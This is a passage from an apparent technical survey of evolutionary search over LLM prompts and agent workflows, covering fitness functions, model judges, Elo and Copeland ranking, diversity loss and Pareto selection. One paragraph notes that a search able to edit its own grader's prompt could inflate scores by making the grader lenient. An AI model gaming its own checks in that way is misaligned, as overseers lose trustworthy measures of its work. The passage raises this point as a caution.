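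The search starts from a single model call and runs for 40 iterations. In each one, the meta-agent receives a parent workflow with its error logs, a high-scoring workflow and one with a different structure. It writes a diagnosis of the parent's faults and then a complete new workflow, so prompts, code and structure can all change at once. The program runs the new workflow in a sandbox on half the validation cases. Only candidates above a threshold go on to the other half, and survivors join one of two separate populations, which help preserve variety.

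Code computes the fitness as an average over cases of

R = 0.9·S + 0.05/(1 + 5·K) + 0.05/(1 + T/60)

where S is the score on the task, K is the cost and T is the running time in seconds. Cutting the time from 60 seconds to nearly zero adds 0.025 to R, as much as a gain of 2.8 percentage points in accuracy. Accuracy therefore dominates, but a large saving can outweigh a small loss.

With GPT-4o mini, HyEvo averaged 84.82% on the five benchmarks, 2.57 points above AFlow. Its savings in cost and time were larger, and Xu and colleagues ran AFlow themselves for that comparison. On a set of Python programming tasks, HyEvo cut the average cost from 0.105 to 0.008 cents and the average time from 23.9 to 2.4 seconds, while raising the score from 81.52% to 83.28%. On competition mathematics, it roughly halved the cost and cut the time from 139 to 31 seconds.

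Xu and colleagues credit the code steps for these savings. The best workflow for mathematics fits that explanation. Model steps do the reasoning, a code step checks the answer's format, and a correction step runs only if the check fails. The shop's date check is structured in much the same way. But the experiments that removed parts of HyEvo never removed the code steps, so the savings could also come from a fitness function that rewards workflows that cost less.

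One of those experiments did test the written diagnosis. Without it, validation accuracy stopped at 76.47% within ten iterations, while the full system reached 80.67%. Those percentages fit a validation set of 119 problems, which would make the difference five problems. The held-out cases showed the same trend, but the experiment only modestly supports the claim that diagnosis is necessary.

### Tuning an existing agent

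HyEvo builds a workflow from scratch, but many users already have an agent and want to improve it. In *Evolving Excellence*, Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025) describe Artemis, a commercial optimizer for existing agents. Many of them work for TurinTech AI, which develops it. Artemis scans an agent's files for things it can change: prompts, tool descriptions, the choice of model for each task, and numerical settings such as time limits. The list does not include the order of the steps.

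Artemis uses a genetic algorithm in which models mutate and combine the text of each component. When components interact, it can also search combinations of their versions with Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next combination to try based on the scores so far. A user can state the goal in words, and a model then interprets the benchmark results according to that goal. A model can also score candidates quickly to remove weak ones, but the final measurements come from running the benchmark.

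| Agent | Task | Measure | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 40 programming-contest problems | Share accepted | 66.0% | 75.0% | 0.10 |
| Mini-SWE | Speeding up code in nine Python projects | Performance score | 0.891 | 0.981 | < 0.005 |
| CrewAI | Olympiad-style mathematics | Tokens per problem | 12,033 | 7,330 | < 0.000001 |
| MathTales | 300 school mathematics problems | Share correct | 59% | 81% | < 0.001 |

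The largest gain in accuracy came from one of the smallest searches, which ran two generations of three candidates each. This is probably because the starting prompts left a lot of room for improvement. Brookes and colleagues conclude that vague starting prompts benefit most. The gain for ALE could be due to chance, and its search took 411 hours.

The search reduced CrewAI's cost but also lowered its accuracy from 82% to 76%, partly because the new token limits make the most expensive problems fail immediately. Failing early on those problems reduces cost, which was the search's objective.

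CrewAI also shows a danger specific to searches that edit whole agents. One prompt in the configuration files tells a model to compare each solution with the correct answer and return 1 or 0. A search that can edit its own grader can raise the score by making the grader lenient. Accuracy fell in this case, so there is no sign that this happened, but the shop should not let the search edit its judge's prompt.

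### Which changes account for the gains?

An evolved agent usually differs from its starting version in several places, and the final score alone does not show which changes mattered. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which ones did in *Beneath the Surface*. They kept the model fixed as GPT-5.4 and evolved the harness, meaning everything around the model, with four methods: GEPA, AHE, HyperAgents and A-Evolve. They used two coding agents. The search could edit the source code of MiniSWE, but could change only the outer layers of Codex. The agents were tested on 97 banking customer-service cases and 89 command-line tasks, and the benchmarks' own checks provided the fitness scores.

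For eight of the sixteen evolved agents, the researchers isolated two groups of changes and applied each group on its own to the starting agent. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

| Tasks, agent and method | Start | One group of changes alone | Another group alone | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4 | Display of tool output: 28.2 | Instructions: 32.1 | 32.9 |
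| Banking, MiniSWE, HyperAgents | 27.4 | Structured tools: 34.4 | Instructions: 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Banking, Codex, AHE | 30.3 | Guidance inserted at run time: 29.6 | Prompt and skill files: 34.8 | 36.2 |
| Banking, Codex, HyperAgents | 30.3 | Guidance inserted at run time: 37.2 | Skill files: 36.5 | 36.9 |
| Command line, MiniSWE, AHE | 65.9 | Instructions: 67.7 | Checks before submission: 69.1 | 70.2 |
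| Command line, MiniSWE, GEPA | 65.9 | Task guidance: 67.3 | Choice of command shell: 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Command line, Codex, AHE | 69.9 | Prompt and skill file: 70.2 | Saved state and context settings: 69.9 | 72.1 |
| Command line, Codex, HyperAgents | 69.9 | Prompt and skill file: 69.1 | Installing tools at the start: 68.0 | 72.6 |

The gains come from different types of components in different cases. In both banking cases with AHE, written instructions account for most of the improvement. For HyperAgents with MiniSWE, replacing shell commands with properly described tools improved results more on its own than the whole evolved agent did. On the command line, code that checks the work before submission scored 69.1%, compared with 67.7% for written advice to check it.

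For the banking cases, Wang and colleagues also estimated how far two groups of changes interfere with each other:

I = (S_AB − S₀) − [(S_A − S₀) + (S_B − S₀)]

where S₀ is the starting score, S_A and S_B are the scores with one group each, and S_AB is the score with both. A negative value means that the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Both HyperAgents cases were clearly negative, at −6.3 points (95% interval −11.7 to −1.2) with MiniSWE and −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) with Codex. With Codex, either group alone delivers roughly the full gain. Both contain similar advice about finding the right tool and formatting its inputs, so they probably duplicate each other more than they conflict. The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, since neither group helps alone but the complete agent improves by 2.7 points. A search that tested one change at a time would have discarded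 both.

Fifteen of the sixteen separate groups beat a generic reminder to inspect the tools and verify the result, so telling the agent to be careful doesn't fully explain the gains. The smaller differences deserve caution because success rates typically varied by two to five points between attempts at the whole benchmark, each method ran once per setting, and the researchers chose the eight cases partly because their changes were easy to separate.

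The averages also hide losses on individual tasks. Each of the sixteen evolved agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, but lost others that the starting agent had solved at least once. HyperAgents with MiniSWE raised the banking success rate by 5.2 points, gaining thirteen tasks and losing ten. In the shop, a new workflow could raise the average grade even if it no longer handled guarantee claims.

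### A workflow search with a judge as fitness

Seven of the eight searches whose fitness this section describes select candidates by programmatic benchmark scores: HyEvo, JudgeFlow, Artemis, GEPA, AHE, HyperAgents and A-Evolve. JudgeFlow and A-Evolve also use a judge, but only to diagnose failures. The comparisons that include ADAS and AFlow rely on answer keys and unit tests too.

The eighth is Mimosa, a system by Legrand and colleagues. A model designs a graph of agents for a scientific task, and the agents write and run code using tools the system has found. A judge scores the run, and its feedback guides the next version of the graph. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its model, Mimosa succeeded on 43.1% of the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems from four scientific fields. It did better than both a single agent and a fixed workflow with several agents.

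The benchmark has known correct results, so the 43.1% does not depend on the judge's opinion. But it is unclear how much the judge contributed to that result. Legrand and colleagues say the judge's feedback drives refinement, although they also describe the benchmark's ground truth as a fitness signal for evolution. The benefit of repeated refinement also varied with the underlying model. Mimosa refines a workflow for one task at a time, which is closer to evolving a single answer than to evolving the shop's pipeline. There is still no sound evidence that a judge alone can guide a search to a better workflow for tickets that were not used in the search.

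## How does a model's judgment become a fitness score?

A judge most naturally writes a comment, such as "polite, but the customer still doesn't know where to send the kettle", but selection needs something a program can sort. So far the shop's judge has given grades from 0 to 10, but it could also tick off a list of requirements or pick the better of two replies. The format affects how much noise reaches selection and which differences between candidates the search can detect. The designer has to decide what the judge will read before choosing a format.

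### Judging the output or judging the prompt

A judge can score a candidate by reading its output or by reading its prompt. The two scores can differ widely. For example, no reader would have picked Promptbreeder's winning "SOLUTION" prompt as a good instruction.

Bharthulwar, Rho and Brown (2025), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization Discovers Emergent Multimodal Reasoning Strategies in Vision-Language Models*, use both kinds of evidence. They evolve prompts for a model that answers questions about images, with the fitness function

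fitness = (1 − λ) × task score + λ × critic score

A program computes the task score, for example as the percentage of correct answers on a small random batch of labelled questions. The critic is GPT-4o-mini, which reads only the prompt. It marks the prompt from 1 to 5 on relevance to the task, logical flow, and clarity, and combines the marks into a total out of 100. The weight λ is 0.25, so three points from the critic count as much as one point on the task.

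Suppose one prompt answers 66% of the questions correctly and gets 70 from the critic, while another answers 60% correctly and gets 90. Their fitness scores are 67.0 and 67.5, so the less accurate prompt wins. On a batch of twenty questions, six percentage points is about one answer, so preferring the clearer prompt may be reasonable. Bharthulwar and colleagues describe the critic as a regularizer that discourages mutations from turning prompts into nonsense, and they say it lets the search work with as few as twenty labelled examples.

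Their evidence for that is weak. Without image tools, their prompts beat Promptbreeder's on six of nine tasks, but their search also started from prompts written for images and used different mutation instructions. They say they chose 0.25 based on ablations (tests that change or remove one part of a system), but they show no results for other values.

A critic that reads only the prompt cannot determine whether the prompt works, so a search that used only the critic's score would favor well-written prompts, whether or not they worked. The other searches in this section have the judge score outputs, then assign each score to the prompt or workflow that produced the output.

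### A single grade

In the simplest format, the judge gives each output one number, and the program averages these numbers over the selection cases. The program can store the average and use it to compare candidates from different rounds without running them again.

The weakness of single grades is that the judge scores each reply in a separate call, with no other replies or earlier grades for comparison. Only the wording of the grading guide defines the difference between a 7 and an 8. *HPSS* (2025), a method for tuning the judge's prompt, improves single grades more than pairwise comparisons, which suggests that single grades depend more on the guide's wording.

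Grades also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. When Zhao and colleagues had a judge grade a small model's unaided answers from 1 to 5 on BigGen, a test of reasoning, planning and similar abilities, the average was 4.28. A search that starts there has little room to show improvement, and many candidates will get the same grade.

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, chose a prompt from the same pool of 50 question-answering prompts in two ways, by highest average grade from 1 to 5 and by best results in head-to-head comparisons. The prompt chosen by comparison was better in seven of eight combinations of model and task. The final measure was also a grade from a judge, but that judge was given the reference answers.

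### A checklist, and the case of MADE

A checklist replaces one vague question with several narrow ones. For the leaking kettle, the judge might have to say whether the reply recognizes the product as a kettle, states the returns policy, gives a next step and avoids dates that the articles do not contain. If requirement i gets vᵢ = 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, then

fitness = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

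and a reply that fails only on the next step scores 3/4. Narrow questions leave less room for taste, and a "no" tells the rewriting model what to fix. But a quality that is missing from the list has no influence on selection, and with equal weights an invented refund date costs no more than a missing next step.

The checklist is the central idea of MADE, Zhao and colleagues' system for evolving four answers to one instruction over three rounds. A small model, gpt-4.1-nano, writes and revises the answers, and the larger gpt-4o judges them.

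| Benchmark | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | Who did the final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software development) | Requirements met | 48.5% | 61.9% | Not named |
| InfoBench, hard set (instructions with many constraints) | Answers meeting every constraint | 72% | 95% | Not named |
| BigGen (reasoning, planning and similar abilities) | Average grade, 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | The judge agent |
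| MatPlotBench (drawing charts) | Similarity to a reference chart, 0 to 100 | 46.20 | 59.85 | The judge agent |

"Before" means the best of the first four solutions for DevAI and one direct attempt by a model for the other benchmarks. On DevAI, MADE already led GPT-Pilot, its strongest rival, by nearly nine points before the first round of evolution, and it finished 22 points ahead.

The share of requirements met rose by 13 points, but the share of DevAI tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 55 tasks with 365 requirements, so the number of solved tasks fell from two to one, which could easily be chance. The lack of any increase in finished programs, despite the gain in requirements, is more telling. A fitness function that averages over requirements gives the last missing requirement the same weight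 as the first, but a customer who needs a working program would give the last one much more.

The lost task is also slightly puzzling, because MADE always carries its best solution into the next round. The judge may have rated the complete program lower than the final scorer did, or the two figures may come from separate runs.

The judge's comments helped the search. When Zhao and colleagues passed on only the numerical scores, the chart result fell from 59.85 to 54.30. That was still about eight points above the direct attempt, so the comments account for roughly 40% of the improvement, as measured by the same judge.

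Zhao and colleagues conclude that evolution driven only by a model's judgments is feasible and reliably beats a single attempt. On BigGen, the only evidence for this is that the judge rated highly the answers it had helped to select. The chart result is somewhat stronger evidence. The same judge scored it, but the final score measured similarity to a reference image, while selection used a list of requirements.

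The DevAI and InfoBench results are hard to interpret without knowing who or what scored them. The rivals' DevAI scores don't match the published human verdicts. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, experts found that GPT-Pilot met 28.96% of requirements, counting prerequisites. Zhao and colleagues report 39.89% for the same system and measure, so either they used new runs or something other than those experts did the scoring. Ordinary model judges agree with people only 60 to 70% of the time on this benchmark, so if one did the scoring, its errors could be large compared with a gain of 13 points. An agent that also examines the intermediate steps agrees with people about 90% of the time.

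### Consistent scores can be consistently wrong

Zhao and colleagues also offer evidence that the judge is stable. They scored charts ten times each at a high temperature and, in a separate test, five times each after resizing the images and adding noise. Their measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = B / (B + W)

where B is the variance between different charts and W is the variance between repeated scores of the same chart. An ICC of 1 means that repeated scores never differ. A single score had an ICC of 0.895 at high temperature and 0.933 with altered images. The average of ten scores reached 0.988, which follows from the arithmetic, because averaging ten scores divides W by ten.

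These figures show whether the judge gives the same work about the same score each time (reliability), but not whether the score tracks the quality people care about (validity). Even a program that scored the shop's replies by word count would have a perfect ICC. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the judge, such as an answer key, a test or the opinion of someone who knows the subject.

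An intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures the reliability of scores, depends on how varied the cases are. Suppose repeated scores of one chart have a standard deviation of 7 points. If the standard deviation between charts is about 20 points, the ICC is 400 / (400 + 49), or 0.89. Late in a search the candidates are closely related, and if the standard deviation between them is only 5 points, the ICC drops to 25 / (25 + 49), or 0.34, with the same judge. The p-values that Zhao and colleagues report are consistent with a sample of about fifteen charts, presumably of mixed quality. Zhao and colleagues also found that good charts got steadier scores than bad ones, which would help in the later rounds.

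### Choosing the better of two

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs for the same case and picks one, so it no longer has to apply a numerical scale consistently. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a very small search that keeps only the current best prompt and repeats four steps ten times.

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the champion and its outputs on three questions, and writes a revised prompt.
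2. GPT-4o-mini answers the three questions with the revised prompt.
3. GPT-4o-mini compares the new outputs with the champion's, in four rounds with the order randomized.
4. The prompt with the better outputs becomes or remains champion.

A search that keeps only one survivor can rely entirely on a judge for selection and needs no correct answers, although it is barely evolutionary. The search cost about $0.15 per dataset.

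The random order matters because judges often favour an output for its position. Suppose a judge would prefer B's reply to D's 60% of the time on average, but being shown first adds 15 percentage points and being shown second subtracts 15. If the program always shows B second, B wins only 45% of its comparisons with D and loses to a worse candidate. Random order brings B's long-run rate back to 60%, although any one verdict may still reflect position. The program can instead ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie when the verdicts differ. Neither method corrects other biases, such as a preference for longer replies.

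Xiang and colleagues scored their finished prompts on five benchmarks with known answers. They report an average of 66.9 (the five scores in their table average 67.2), compared with 63.8 for the starting prompt and 66.6 for the best of the rival optimizers, which used answer keys during the search. Searching with a judge that had no answers therefore worked about as well as searching with answer keys, at least with these models.

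The score rose by 7.5 points on puzzles about whether a walker returns to the starting point, but by 2 points or less on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and fact-checking. One likely reason for the difference is that a small model cannot reliably recognize a correct answer to a question it cannot answer itself.

The writing, role-play and humanities tasks had no answer key, so GPT-4o compared the outputs from before and after optimization and picked the optimized ones in most cases. GPT-4o is a larger model from the same family as the one that did the selecting, so the two may well favor similar outputs.

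### Turning matches into ratings

Pairwise verdicts say who won each match, but a population needs a ranking. Chess has the same problem, and many chess organizations use Elo ratings. If candidate i has rating rᵢ and meets candidate j, its expected score is

eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

and its new rating is

rᵢ′ = rᵢ + K(sᵢ − eᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one match can move a rating.

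Suppose two prompts rated 1000 and 1100 are compared, K is 32, and the lower-rated prompt wins. Its expected score was 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36, so it gains 32 × 0.64, about 20 points. The ratings become roughly 1020 and 1080. If the higher-rated prompt had won, it would have gained fewer than 12 points, because that result would have been less surprising.

*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings as the fitness in DEEVO, an evolutionary search over prompts. The search starts with ten prompts, each rated 1000, and runs for five generations. In each generation, the program pairs the prompts at random and runs both members of a pair on one task input. Two copies of a model then debate, each defending one output with an opening statement and three rounds of rebuttal, and a model picks the winner. Another model reads the transcript and writes a child prompt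 that combines the strengths of both parents. The program also mutates 40% of the children. Children start at 1000, and a quota reserves places for them in the next generation.

The ratings rest on very little evidence. Ten prompts are paired at random, and each plays one match per generation, so even a prompt that survives every generation plays only five matches, each on one input. Correct predictions correlated at 0.137 with the population's average rating and at 0.156 with its highest. Nair and colleagues point out that both correlations are statistically significant, but even the larger one accounts for about 2% of the variation. That figure somewhat understates the ratings' value, because correlations with single right-or-wrong outcomes are usually low, but the result is still weak support for treating Elo as a stand-in for accuracy.

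The final results are better than those correlations would suggest. The test closest to the shop's situation is ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations from clothing retail, which was scored against held-out labels and not by the judge. DEEVO's prompt reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for Xiang and colleagues' method and 74.5% for a plain instruction to reason step by step.

Most of the advantage came from the debate. When a single judge call replaced it, accuracy fell to 74.1%, about the same as with the step-by-step instruction. The debate gives the judge more text to consider, but that text can focus on appearances. In a transcript that Nair and colleagues print, the debaters comment on how structured each output is in almost the same words each round.

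On the navigation puzzles, DEEVO scored 97.0 and Xiang and colleagues' method scored 97.2, but these scores may not be comparable. The table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model for every method, yet the scores for four of the rival methods, including the 97.2, are identical to those Xiang and colleagues had published for GPT-4o-mini.

For open-ended writing, role play and humanities tasks, a model judge chose DEEVO's outputs over those of Xiang and colleagues' method in 67 to 85% of comparisons. Nair and colleagues do not say which model they used as the judge. They swapped the positions of the outputs in half of the trials, which controls for position bias but not for a bias toward longer answers. The winning prompts they print are long lists of demands that could well produce longer answers.

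### When verdicts go round in a circle

Pairwise verdicts can also be intransitive, meaning that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. This can happen by chance, but also when every verdict is sensible. For example, it can happen if the judge prefers whichever reply is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Completeness | Y | Z | X |
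| Clarity | Z | X | Y |

Suppose X beats Y on accuracy and clarity, Y beats Z on accuracy and completeness, and Z beats X on completeness and clarity. A search that keeps only the current winner could replace Y with X, then X with Z, then Z with something like Y, and log three improvements while ending roughly where it started. Elo ratings hide this cycle because they rank all three on a single scale. If each starts at 1000 and they play those matches in that order with K = 32, Z finishes first by a fraction of a point, mainly because it won the last match.

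Wu and colleagues therefore use a rule that allows for circles. Their Prompt Duel Optimizer picks the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every other candidate more than half the time, if there is one. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of opponents a candidate beats more than half the time. X, Y and Z would each score 1, and the optimizer breaks such ties by average win rate.

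Fifty prompts make 1,225 pairs, too many to compare thoroughly, so the optimizer uses double Thompson sampling to choose which pairs to compare. For each pair, it records the wins on both sides and keeps a probability distribution over the true win rate. If one prompt leads another by 7 wins to 3, a random draw from that distribution still puts the other ahead about 11% of the time, but this almost never happens when the lead is 70 to 30.

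The program picks the first prompt for a duel from those that could still plausibly beat the most opponents. It makes a random draw for each of their pairs and takes the prompt with the most wins. It picks the second from opponents that the first has not yet clearly beaten, drawing again and taking the strongest challenger. Most comparisons are therefore between good prompts whose order is still uncertain. After rounds 10 and 20 of 30, the program drops the ten lowest-ranked prompts and has a model write ten new ones from the top three.

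Wu and colleagues tested this on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the prompts and judging the outputs. If two outputs gave different answers, the model picked the one it judged correct. If the answers matched, it picked the one with better reasoning. On held-out questions, the winning prompts were more accurate than those from every other label-free method in 13 of the 16 tasks. On one logic task about who is lying, accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best method.

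Together with the results from Xiang and colleagues and from ABCD, this is reasonable evidence that a judge alone can select better prompts. No one has shown as much for whole workflows. But the independent evidence comes from tasks with answer keys, where the shop would not need a judge.

Those answer keys also let Wu and colleagues measure how often the judge was right when two prompts gave different answers.

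| Judge | Identifying geometric shapes | Tracking seven objects | Who is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

Llama's judgments were barely informative on the geometry task, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The prompt selected using Llama scored 59.8%, but when the researchers used labels to choose from the same candidates, they found one that scored 71.2%. In another test with 20 prompts, the search reached the best prompt by the fourth round with a perfect judge, while the prompt selected using Llama stayed between sixth and eighth place. More rounds did not help because Llama's errors on this task did not average out.

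Wu and colleagues also tested the optimizer on open-ended questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. Here Llama also graded the final answers, from 1 to 5, with access to the reference answers. To check for circularity, Wu and colleagues sampled ten prompts from their own method and ten from Xiang and colleagues' method, and had four other models regrade the stored answers for one type of question. Their method led by 0.18 points under Llama's grading and by 0.09 to 0.20 under the other models' grading. A quirk of Llama is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, although different models can share a bias.

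They also asked ten graduate students to compare 20 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. On average, 87% of the students agreed with Llama's preference. The check was small and covered only pairs whose answers Llama had graded differently, but it is the only one in these four studies of judge-driven search in which people evaluated the results.

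## Why do populations lose variety, and what preserves it?

Once every candidate has a score, the shop's program can keep the best ones and breed from them. But after a few generations, the survivors are often close relatives that succeed and fail on the same tickets. This population costs as much to run as a varied one but explores little more than a single candidate would. Variety can disappear for four different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

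### Selection that favours one family or one style

Copying the leader is enough by itself to eliminate variety. Suppose the shop keeps 16 candidates, and the best one and its descendants each leave two near-copies per generation. The family grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 members, filling the population in four generations. It would fill a population of 1,024 in ten. The leader doesn't have to be better than the others. An erratic judge may have scored it too high in one round, and its descendants can replace its rivals before its scores drop.

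A judge that rewards one style can reduce variety even while many families survive. Suppose half of the *reply* prompts ask for bullet points and half for ordinary paragraphs. Customers like both equally, but the judge gives bullet points 7.5 and paragraphs 7.0. If the program draws parents in proportion to their scores, the ratio of bullet-point prompts to paragraph prompts grows by about 7% per generation, and bullet points reach 90% of the population after about 32 generations. If the program keeps only the higher-scoring half and the prompts are otherwise equal, paragraphs disappear in one generation. There seem to be no direct measurements of this effect in prompt or workflow search, so its usual size is unknown.

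### The rewriting model's habits and its memory

Variety can also run out without selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, gave a model a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked for a mutated version. Each valid result became the next parent, whatever its quality, for 300 steps. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs. To separate structure from detail, they reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the loops and conditions but replaces both "turn left" and "move forward" with ACTION.

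In 87% of the 150 chains, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced fewer than 20 different skeletons. More than 93% of the mutations in those chains therefore returned to a structure the model had already used. Some chains ended up alternating between the same two programs. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 skeletons per chain from the same starting points.

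The wording of the instruction made a large and unpredictable difference. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 52 programs but only 1.7 skeletons. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as the random operator. Results also varied by model. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained six programs that shared a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 skeletons. However, Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once. They also used a tiny programming language and did not measure whether any of the programs worked, so the random operator's variety may have been mostly useless.

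Making more parallel calls to a model doesn't remove its tendencies. *DEI* (2026) points out that FunSearch sends all its parallel calls to the same model, so random sampling is the only source of variety. If the shop's rewriting model tends to produce prompts that request "warm, concise and professional" replies, a hundred calls will mostly produce variations of that instruction.

The history of the search can narrow the proposals further. Many optimizers show the model a summary of earlier attempts, most of which failed. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then tends to propose something close to what it has just read. If the shop's record contains twenty experiments with tone, the next idea will probably concern tone too, even when the fault is in *retrieve*.

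Yan and colleagues observed this kind of stagnation in searches for an equation that fits simulated data, with fitness computed by code. Runs that didn't find a good equation early usually stayed stuck. To test the explanation, they started with a version that added every attempt to the prompt, then pruned weak ideas from the record. The average and best results improved considerably, which supports their account. But the worst runs remained stuck, because pruning never removes the best idea so far, even if that idea is a dead end.

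### Different words, same behaviour

Two prompts, like two of the shop's refund replies, can mean the same thing in different words, or opposite things in almost the same words. A measure of variety therefore has to specify what it compares, such as wording or meaning.

| Measure | What it compares | Kind of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct candidates | Exact texts | Wording |
| Jaccard distance | Short sequences of tokens; 0 if two texts have the same ones, 1 if they have none in common | Wording |
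| Embedding distance | Lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text | Meaning of the text |
| Case profile | Which selection cases each candidate passes | Behaviour |
| Output distance | What two programs return for the same inputs | Behaviour |

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* measures the novelty of prompts by embedding distance, but measures the novelty of equations and packing rules by comparing their outputs on fixed inputs. For a pipeline like the shop's, the case profile is probably the most useful measure, since the search has already collected the scores.

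If candidates can be sorted into kinds, an effective count summarizes how evenly they are spread:

N_eff = exp(−Σₚ πₚ ln πₚ)

where πₚ is the share of candidates of kind p. Two kinds with 25 candidates each give an effective count of 2. If one kind has 49 candidates and the other has 1, the count is only 1.10, although both kinds are still present.

*An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used this count to compare surface variety with variety of approach. In one set of experiments, models wrote low-level programs called kernels for graphics chips, and code measured their speed. A separate model labelled each kernel's route, meaning how it divided up the computation, without knowing which optimizer had written it. At the end of the search, the ten fastest kernels in a run represented on average only 1.03 to 1.14 effective routes, depending on the model,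 so they mostly shared one approach. For three of the four models, the code of those kernels still differed, with an average Jaccard distance of 0.55 to 0.72.

The ten fastest kernels will have much in common if one route is faster than the rest, so a low count alone doesn't prove that the search has failed. Ran and colleagues therefore also look for a large gap to a known good solution and a long period without progress while much of the budget remains. Across 161 runs on kernels, molecules and networks, 55.3% showed all three signs, and another 23% showed weaker evidence of a harmful collapse.

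They also found a likely reason why new approaches die out. The first kernel on a new route was usually slower than the current best, which had already been improved many times. The search made only a handful of further attempts on routes that started behind, but dozens on routes that started ahead. Even the route used by human experts almost always started behind. This is a correlation, but it fits the way selection works, since a rule that compares a first attempt with a heavily improved kernel will usually reject the first attempt.

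Populations can also lose variety very early. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a loop in which one model writes questions and another learns to solve them. Nearly all of the question-writer's loss of variety occurred between the first and second iterations, so a remedy applied only after the search visibly stagnates may come too late. However, that loop retrains the models, and a search over prompts may lose variety more slowly.

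### Per-case Pareto selection

GEPA's rule for choosing parents protects candidates that are good at something the leader is bad at. It uses the score on each selection case before it uses any total.

1. For each selection case, it finds the highest score that any candidate has achieved and lists the candidates with that score.
2. It combines the lists and removes every candidate that another one dominates. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one.
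3. It counts the cases on which each remaining candidate has the best score.
4. It draws a parent at random, with chances proportional to those counts.

The candidates that remain after the second step form the per-case Pareto front. Suppose the shop has three candidates and ten cases, and each candidate either passes or fails each case.

| Candidate | Cases passed | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
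| A | 1–7 | 0.7 | Stays, with the best score on 7 cases |
| B | 6–10 | 0.5 | Stays, with the best score on 5 cases |
| C | 1–6 | 0.6 | Drops out, because A dominates it |

A passes every case that C passes, plus case 7, so the program drops C even though its average is higher than B's. It then draws A and B in the ratio 7 to 5, so A becomes the parent 58% of the time and B 42%. A rule that kept the two candidates with the highest averages would have kept A and C and dropped B, the only candidate that passes cases 8 to 10. If those cases are the shop's guarantee claims, the ability to answer them would have to arise again through later mutations.

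Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, keeping the rest of GEPA unchanged. One alternative always mutates the candidate with the highest average score. The other, beam search, keeps the four best candidates. They used each benchmark's own metric as the fitness function. The table gives test scores.

| Rule for choosing parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average | Gain |
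|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 | – |
| Always the best | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| Per-case Pareto | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 | +12.44 |

Pareto selection roughly doubled the gain. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, always taking the best candidate produced a prompt more than six points worse than the original. One search under that rule found a single improvement, then used the rest of its budget trying unsuccessfully to refine it. Keeping the four candidates with the best average scores didn't help on average, perhaps because they can be close relatives, as with A and C. The margins are large, but they come from one small model on four tasks.

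### Winning a place on the front by luck

Per-case selection relies on individual scores, which are noisy. Suppose ten equally good candidates each have a 0.3 chance of passing a given case. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Some candidates will therefore seem better than others on nearly every case, even though they differ only by luck.

The domination test removes few of these lucky candidates. With twenty cases, a given rival has less than a 1% chance of passing every case that one of them passes, so each of the ten has at least a 92% chance of staying on the front. Keeping ten equally good candidates does little harm, but the test also keeps worse ones. A candidate with a true pass rate of 0.2 stays on the front at least 64% of the time against nine rivals with a rate of 0.3, and would then become a parent about two-thirds as often as each of them.

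Noise in a judge's 0-to-10 grades creates a further problem. If repeated grades for the same reply have a standard deviation of one point, the luckiest of ten equal candidates will score about 1.5 points too high on a given ticket, on average. Averaging over twenty tickets would shrink such errors by a factor of more than four, but taking the best score on each ticket selects for them. GEPA also runs each accepted candidate only once per selection case and stores the score, so a fluke 10 can protect a candidate for the rest of the search.

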